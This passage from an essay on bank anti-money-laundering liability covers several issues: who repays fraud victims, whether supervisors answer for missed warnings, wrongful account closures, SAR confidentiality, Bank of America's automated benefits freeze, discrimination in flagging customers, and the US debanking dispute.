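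The bank's defence would be weaker if FinCEN had published a description of this scheme in June, or if the vendor had updated the model in April, so that the January validation no longer applied to the system in use. It would also be weaker if several customers had asked the bank's chatbot whether it was legal to forward money for a stranger, and the chatbot had answered without alerting staff.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a bank knows the sum of what its employees know, even if no single employee has the whole picture. It is less clear when information that only software, such as a chatbot, has handled becomes the bank's knowledge. This uncertainty matters less for reporting, because under the "reason to suspect" test a regulator can argue that the bank should have noticed what was in its own records.

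What counts as a reasonable miss will also change as tools improve. If most similar banks start catching schemes like this one, a bank that still misses them because its model is old will find it harder to argue that the miss was reasonable. A validation report that compares the model only with its own past results wouldn't show that it had fallen behind other banks' models.

Excusing the bank is reasonable if penalties are meant to change behaviour, because the bank had nothing obvious to change. But excusing it does not help the people whose money went through those accounts.

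### Who repays the victim

Since October 7, 2024, payment firms in Britain have had to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The victim's bank pays first, usually within five business days, and the bank that received the money then reimburses it for half. The victim doesn't have to show that either bank's software was at fault.

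If someone loses £10,000, for example, the bank can deduct an excess of up to £100. If it deducts the full £100, the victim gets back £9,900, and each bank pays £4,950. The scheme covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, up to £85,000 per claim. It excludes payments sent abroad, and it excludes cases of gross negligence unless the victim was vulnerable. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but cut it shortly before the scheme began.

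Banks' obligations were much weaker before this rule. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), fraudsters had tricked a couple into sending £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates. The UK Supreme Court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's instructions, and that it had no general duty to refuse a payment the customer had clearly authorised. The new scheme would not cover the couple's loss either, because their money went abroad.

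In the scheme's first nine months, victims got back 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, or about £112 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, which designed it. In 2023, victims recovered 62% of all losses to this type of fraud. That figure includes payments the new scheme doesn't cover, so the two aren't directly comparable, but refunds have become more dependable.

It is less clear whether the scheme has reduced fraud. The trade body UK Finance counted 20% fewer cases in 2024, but the rule was not in force for most of that year. In the first half of 2025, cases fell again while losses rose by 12%. The falling case numbers don't support critics' fears that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless and produce a flood of claims.

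The most useful part of the design may be that the receiving bank pays half of each refund. Suppose a bank unknowingly holds 1,000 mule accounts, each of which receives £5,000 a year from eligible frauds. Its share of the refunds is about £2.5 million. If better software stops 40% of that money from arriving, the bank saves about £1 million a year, even if no regulator inspects the software. Fines for bad compliance programs are rare and come years late, but the bank owes refunds whenever it misses a mule account that receives money from these frauds. This incentive works only for crimes with an identifiable victim, and most drug money has no one to claim it back.

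American victims are in a much weaker position. Federal law limits a consumer's losses when a thief makes an electronic transfer without permission, but that protection generally doesn't apply if the consumer was tricked into making the transfer. Courts have held that the Bank Secrecy Act gives victims no right to sue a bank for a poor AML program. A victim who sues on other grounds, such as helping the fraudster, often has to prove that the bank actually knew about the fraud. Suspicious activity reports are confidential, so victims can't see some of the best evidence.

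In 2018 a fraudster posing as one of its suppliers persuaded Studco, a building supplies company, to send about $559,000 to an account at 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union. The credit union's system generated warnings that the name on the payments didn't match the name on the account, but it produced hundreds or thousands of such warnings a day, and nobody reviewed them. A federal appeals court ruled for the credit union in 2025, because the law on these payments makes the recipient's bank liable only if it actually knew about the mismatch.

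A regulator could therefore argue that an unread alert gave a bank reason to suspect its customer. But if a victim sues, the bank can reply that it didn't know, because nobody read the alert. Perversely, a bank that reads more of its alerts takes on more risk of being sued. Congress could fix this by applying the "reason to suspect" standard to both regulatory cases and victims' lawsuits.

Some victims recover money. JPMorgan agreed in 2023 to pay $290 million to women who had been abused by its former client Jeffrey Epstein and had sued the bank under a federal sex-trafficking law. Western Union forfeited $586 million in 2017, and the government used the money to repay people defrauded through the company's agents. These recoveries depended on a special statute or a government decision. The OCC's $750 million from Bank of America goes to the Treasury.

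### Whether supervisors answer for missed warnings

Supervisors also miss problems. FinCEN accepted UBS's promises in 2018 and, according to Miller Chevalier, learned that UBS had broken them only through a follow-up investigation after a regulatory examination. The OCC examines Bank of America regularly, but it issued its order nearly seven years after the start of the period covered by FinCEN's case. Before the order, the OCC had reported at least one problem, with customer due diligence, and the bank hadn't made acceptable progress on it.

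Congress has tried to limit this kind of patience by requiring federal banking supervisors to issue a formal order when a bank fails to maintain an AML program or to correct a problem with it that the supervisor has already reported. But the supervisor decides whether the failure is serious enough to require an order, and a victim can't easily challenge that decision. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the government was immune from a suit over how federal regulators had supervised a failing savings bank, because their decisions involved policy judgment. British law similarly protects the FCA from most claims for damages unless it acted in bad faith.

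Supervisors answer mainly to legislators and auditors, usually after a scandal. A US Senate investigation in 2012 found that the OCC had identified serious weaknesses at HSBC's American bank for years without taking enforcement action. The OCC changed some of its procedures, and HSBC paid $1.9 billion. In Europe, about €200 billion in suspicious money from abroad passed through the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank. The European Banking Authority investigated the Danish and Estonian supervisors, and its staff drafted a finding that they had broken EU law. In April 2019 the authority's board, made up largely of national supervisors, rejected the finding.

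There are good reasons not to let every victim sue a supervisor. Examiners see only a sample of a bank's work, and the threat of lawsuits could make them demand as much defensive paperwork as banks already produce. But supervisors could tell the public more with little extra work. If every consent order stated when examiners first raised each failing, Congress could see how long the supervisor had let the bank ignore the warning.

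## Who answers when the system flags the wrong customer

Customers whom a bank wrongly suspects often have even less recourse than fraud victims. In the United States, the bank can usually report them, close their accounts and decline to say why, and the law protects it from lawsuits over the report. Regulators sometimes make a bank pay for wrongful freezes, as they did in 2022 after an automated filter at Bank of America had cut people off from their unemployment benefits.

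### From alert to closed account

Suppose the furniture importer is innocent and wants to buy a bankrupt competitor's stock. Monitoring software flags its $120,000 payment to a seller in a new country, and the bank holds the payment and asks for documents. The request goes to a former employee's email address, so nobody replies. Ten days later the seller finds another buyer. The investigator, who still has no explanation, files a suspicious activity report. After a second report, about cash deposits, the bank tells the importer that it will close the account in 30 days and calls this a business decision.

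The importer now has to move its payroll and supplier payments, and the next bank asks whether any other bank has closed its account. The importer complains to its old bank, whose complaints staff may not know why the account was closed, and then to that bank's supervisor. The supervisor can ask whether the bank followed the law but won't normally order it to take a customer back.

The damage began when the bank held the payment before anyone knew whether the alert was right. The alert itself did no harm, and staff close many false alerts that customers never hear about.

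A US bank that files a suspicious activity report doesn't have to close the customer's account, but the report often counts against the customer. American Banker's *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships*, an opinion piece, argues that filing has never been neutral. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, some businesses may have lost access to banking because banks thought they should drop customers with many reports. A restaurant could therefore lose its account over cash deposits that a bank may not need to report under the October 2025 guidance.

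If a bank blocks a customer's money because it mistook them for someone under sanctions, the customer can ask OFAC to release it. Customers whom the bank suspects of money laundering have no equivalent authority to ask.

### What secrecy stops the bank from saying

A US bank may not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, or say anything that would let the customer work it out. Secrecy keeps suspects from moving their money and protects the employees who report them. It also protects innocent customers' reputations, since a report records only a suspicion.

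Banks told regulators in 2025 that they were unsure how much they could say to customers during a fraud investigation. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* (2026), issued with four other agencies in September, responds to those concerns. A bank may ask customers about a payment and discuss the facts, transactions and documents behind a suspicious activity report. For example, a bank may tell a customer that a delay or account closure could relate to suspected fraud, according to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026).

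The importer's bank could therefore have written that it was closing the account because it couldn't determine what the $120,000 payment was for. The importer could have answered with an invoice. A bank can give this kind of explanation even when the suspicion came from a complex model whose score nobody can fully explain, because it can still name the payment its staff couldn't account for.

The statement allows banks to explain account closures but doesn't require them to. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues that regulators should require it. The best objection is that criminals would learn from the explanations what to avoid. A launderer who learns that the bank noticed deposits just under $10,000 will make smaller ones.

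But leaving explanations to each bank's discretion can also reveal which customers a bank has reported. If a bank normally gives reasons but says nothing when it has filed a report, customers can infer from the silence that it has reported them. Banks can avoid this by giving every customer a short factual reason, whether or not they have filed a report.

### Why lawsuits rarely succeed

Federal law shields a bank from liability for reporting a possible crime and for not telling the customer about the report. Courts disagree about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. One federal appeals court required a good-faith suspicion in *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), but another held in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999) that good faith wasn't required.

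The legal protection for banks that report suspicious customers makes sense, because banks would hesitate to report if customers could sue over every mistake. But it doesn't cover decisions to freeze money or close an account. For those, banks rely mostly on their contracts, which usually let them delay suspicious payments and end the relationship when they choose.

British courts have looked more closely at whether a bank really suspected its customer. In *Shah v HSBC Private Bank*, a couple claimed that the bank had cost them more than $300 million by delaying payments while it sought official consent. The Court of Appeal held in 2010 that the bank could be required to prove it had suspected money laundering. The bank proved this at trial and won in 2012. A bank whose software held a payment before any employee formed a suspicion might find this harder to prove.

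US customers have a better chance in court when a statute sets a standard of accuracy. The credit reporting company TransUnion used to mark people as possible matches to OFAC's list after comparing only first and last names. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez in 2011 because of such an alert, and Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed damages over the false alerts only for the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses. The others had the same false alert in their files, but the Court found it had not yet done them any concrete harm.

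### The cheaper mistake

A missed launderer can contribute to a very large fine, while a wrongful closure usually costs the bank only the profit from one account. Let *p* be the probability that a customer is a criminal, *M* the bank's expected loss from keeping a criminal, and *W* its loss from dropping an honest customer. Closing the account is cheaper for the bank when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or:

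*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

If *M* is $20,000 and *W* is $200, the bank saves money by dropping anyone with more than about a 1% chance of being a criminal. Near that cutoff, it drops 99 honest customers for each criminal. Losing the account might cost an honest customer $3,000 in fees and missed sales. If the bank had to pay that too, *W* would rise to $3,200 and the cutoff to about 14%.

The same imbalance encourages banks to set low thresholds for holding payments. False alerts take up staff time, which gives banks a reason to raise those thresholds. But this gives customers little protection against account closure, because banks also save staff time by dropping a harmless customer who keeps triggering alerts.

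Sometimes a firm's cheapest option is to drop a whole group of customers, which compliance staff call de-risking. For example, a firm might have 1,000 customers who regularly send money to a high-risk country. Each brings in $300 a year and costs $250 to monitor, and five of them are criminals.

| | Monitoring costs $250 each | Monitoring costs $100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $300,000 | $300,000 |
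| Monitoring | −$250,000 | −$100,000 |
| Expected loss from five criminals | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| **Result for the bank** | **−$50,000** | **+$100,000** |

In the first case, the bank does better by closing all 1,000 accounts, 995 of which belong to honest people. In the second, cheaper monitoring makes the group worth keeping, so AI could reduce de-risking if it lowers the cost of checking each customer. The numbers are invented, but the US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking also identified profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions.

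### The filter that froze unemployment benefits

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 states through prepaid debit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* describes fraud both by thieves who stole from genuine cardholders and by criminals who obtained benefits and then falsely claimed that money had been stolen.

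When a cardholder reported an unauthorised payment, the bank used to investigate. Staff might compare the payment's location with the customer's home, look at cash machine footage or call the customer. On September 28, 2020, after a surge in claims, the bank replaced these steps for many cardholders with an automated filter with three indicators. If a claim met any of them, the bank rejected it and, for most of the next six months, also froze the account. The customer could not spend the benefits already in the account or receive new ones.

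The CFPB's order found that the bank knew or should have known that some of these decisions would be wrong. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that finding fraud would require a detailed review of individual accounts, which it called "unmanageable" at that volume. The bank also ran the filter over old claims and took back money it had refunded on more than 11,000 of them.

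Some California cardholders learned late, or never, that the bank had frozen their accounts. To regain access, most had to verify their identity again through the state's unemployment agency, which had resolved 1% of calls the previous month. The bank hadn't told the agency about the filter in advance. It made exceptions only for people whose complaints of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press. Customers went weeks or months without benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars.

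In March 2021 the bank switched from freezes to blocks, which customers could lift by proving their identity to the bank itself. It kept using the filter to reject claims until June, by which time it had rejected about 188,000 from customers the CFPB considered wrongly treated.

The CFPB fined the bank $100 million in July 2022, and the OCC fined it another $125 million and ordered restitution (OCC, 2022). The two penalties come to about $1,200 per rejected claim. The CFPB expected compensation to total hundreds of millions of dollars more. The bank had to repay the disputed money, add a lump sum for the harm the freezes caused, and let customers with larger losses apply to an independent administrator. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

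The orders show that a bank can be liable for wrongful flags on a large scale, but they would barely help the furniture importer. Federal law requires banks to investigate a consumer's report of an unauthorised electronic payment, and the CFPB relied partly on that duty. No similar duty applies when a bank closes a business account because it suspects laundering. The ban on freezing accounts solely because of an automated filter wouldn't help either, because it covers only unemployment benefit cards.

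The filter was a short list of indicators, and regulators did not describe it as AI. Its failure resembles the bank's later failure to catch crime, since in both cases the bank used software to avoid reviews it didn't have enough staff to do.

### Who gets flagged

Most of the measured evidence of unequal treatment concerns people's decisions or older rules. In 2023, the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million, including $1.4 million for customers, over its treatment of credit card applicants. From 2015 to 2021, Citibank staff had singled out people whose surnames ended in "-ian" or "-yan", particularly around Glendale, California, because the staff associated Armenian Americans with fraud. The CFPB could penalise Citibank because US law bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain refusals.

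Evidence on religion is less direct, because surveys record customers' experiences but don't show why the bank acted. The Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, which studies American Muslims, found that 27% of the Muslims it surveyed had faced problems with banks, a higher share than among the general public. In a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American charities working abroad had banking difficulties, mostly delayed transfers, and 6% had lost accounts.

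Location also matters. GAO estimated in 2018 that 80% of banks along the US border with Mexico had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money laundering risk. Many of those closures may have been justified, since the region has a high risk of laundering.

Migrants are the newest group to report account closures. Berry (2026) reports in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* that more than 20,000 US consumers abruptly lost accounts within a few months. The immigration crackdown is a plausible explanation, but the number of closures can't show how many of these customers were migrants or whether software selected them.

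There is much less evidence about AI. The US standards institute NIST tested face-matching software in 2019 and found that many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. A bank that used one of these algorithms to search for duplicate accounts would wrongly flag more applicants from those groups. The best algorithms had much smaller differences, and newer ones may do better. For transaction monitoring, researchers at IDSIA and UBS have developed tests for unfairness, but they used simulated payments, so their results can't show how banks treat real customers.

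A model can discriminate without using nationality or religion, because birthplace, address and the countries a customer sends money to can all stand in for them. Some of these facts are also legitimate signs of risk. If a bank's model had learned from Citibank's refusals, it could have treated Armenian surnames or addresses in Glendale as evidence of fraud. Even if the bank had removed surnames from the data, the model could still have used addresses.

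Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service received about 3,900 complaints about closed accounts in the year to March 2024, 44% more than a year earlier. Neither this total nor the share the ombudsman upholds measures how often banks wrongly suspect customers, because a bank can suspect the right person and still handle the closure badly, and many innocent customers never complain.

The American figures are even harder to use. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints on all subjects in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, and blamed abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). In August 2026 it said it would stop publishing customers' descriptions of what happened because they were one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). The descriptions were one-sided, but they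 also helped outsiders spot patterns in account closures.

Banks could measure how often they wrongly close accounts themselves, as a counterpart to below-threshold testing, by giving a random sample of closures to investigators who don't know the original decision. If the investigators would have kept 30% of those customers, the bank would have good reason to change its criteria.

### Rights to reasons and human review

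The EU's general data protection law gives people a right not to face significant decisions that software makes alone, with exceptions for consent, contracts and specific laws. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's top court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a vendor's money-laundering score that bank staff almost always follow. But only individuals have this right, so the importer's company couldn't use it.

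The new EU anti-money-laundering regulation gives customers of banks and other covered firms more protection. Article 76 requires meaningful human intervention before a firm drops a customer, and it lets customers obtain an explanation of a decision that involved automation and challenge it. It also limits automated systems to data the firm obtained through customer due diligence, which should exclude material such as social media posts collected for other purposes. The right to an explanation does not cover suspicious activity reports, so a firm that closes an account soon after filing one may explain very little, and the customer will struggle to tell whether secrecy required this.

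Britain relaxed its limits on automated decisions in 2025, but people still have the right to contest a significant decision and have a person review it. Britain also introduced stronger rules on closing accounts, which apply to contracts made since April 28, 2026.

| | EU, from July 2027 | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice before closure** | Usually two months | 90 days under the new contracts | Whatever the contract provides |
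| **Reason for closure** | On request, if the decision involved automation | Specific written reasons under the new contracts | Usually voluntary for a deposit account |
| **Human involvement** | Required before a firm drops a customer because of an automated process | On request, for significant automated decisions about people | No general requirement |
| **Outside review** | Courts and national complaint bodies | The ombudsman or the courts | The courts, while agencies mainly pass complaints on |

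Under exceptions in the British rules, a bank can close an account without the full notice if it reasonably believes that someone is using it for serious crime, and it needn't give reasons if doing so would be unlawful. The customers most likely to have been flagged by mistake are therefore also the most likely to fall under an exception.

The ombudsman partly makes up for this. It is free for individuals and small businesses, and it can order compensation. It can also look at a bank's evidence in confidence, so someone independent can decide whether the bank had a fair reason without revealing a report to the customer. This is probably the most useful remedy for the importer, because a right to an explanation doesn't help when the explanation is secret. But the review usually comes after the closure, and compensation may not bring back a lost supplier.

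### The US dispute over debanking

On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "debanking", which means denying customers services because of their political or religious beliefs or lawful business. It told regulators to stop criticising banks over reputation risk and to look for past cases of debanking. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC Issues Preliminary Findings on Its Supervisory Review* (2025) describes the resulting review of the nine largest national banks.

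The OCC published its final report in October 2026. It concluded that all nine of the largest national banks had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led them to deny or limit services on these grounds, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). The policies restricted businesses in industries such as coal mining, firearms, tobacco and digital assets. Comptroller Jonathan Gould called the evidence "irrefutable".

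The individual cases are the strongest part of that evidence. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) reports that PNC refused a credit line to a media company after staff objected to its owners' conservative views. Capital One turned away groups that supported abortion rights as well as a gun rights organisation. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly declined services to a conservative retailer, and employees later removed references to the retailer's politics from internal records. If a bank trained a risk model on records like those, the refusals would look like ordinary risk decisions.

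The OCC reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of documents but couldn't determine how common debanking was. Some of the cases don't show that politics caused the refusal. For example, TD Bank staff discussed an anti-immigration group's views when the group applied for a pandemic loan, but the group withdrew because it didn't qualify. The cases also mostly concern policies and staff judgment, so they are poor evidence of how monitoring software affects customers.

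Critics question the legal basis too. After the preliminary findings in December 2025, the Georgetown law professor Adam Levitin wrote that the banks' conduct was "100% legal" and that the OCC had found heightened review, not refusals (Banking Dive). The cases in the final report weaken his claim about refusals but not his claim about legality, because US law doesn't generally require a bank to accept customers whose politics its staff dislike. Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) describes experts who see political motives in the report.

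The CFPB has since begun acting against the nine banks, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026). Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* notes that these actions could test both the limits of the agency's authority and its promise to avoid novel legal theories.

Banks reply that the government orders them both to drop risky customers and to keep them, and they have a good case about the past. Winston & Strawn's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings from Debanking Investigation* notes that many of the criticised practices appear consistent with the standards OCC examiners once used. JPMorgan says years of regulatory scrutiny made the industry too cautious, and the administration agrees.

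The conflict is smaller for decisions banks make now. Gould says banks don't have to serve everyone but should judge each customer by objective, risk-based criteria. A bank can meet that standard and still drop a suspected launderer. The OCC accepts that anti-money-laundering duties can justify a refusal, but warns that a bank might use them as a "pretext". An examiner would need the bank's reasons to tell a justified refusal from a pretext, and would have difficulty doing so if the bank kept only a score.

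Banks still risk being judged in hindsight. If a bank keeps the importer after a careful review and the importer turns out to be a launderer, a regulator may treat the earlier alerts as warnings the bank ignored. In 2020, Congress solved a narrow version of this problem by protecting banks that keep an account open at the written request of law enforcement. Regulators could similarly give some credit to a bank that investigated an alert properly, recorded why it believed the customer and continued to monitor the account. That would make it less risky to keep a doubtful customer, so banks would have less reason to drop so many honest ones.
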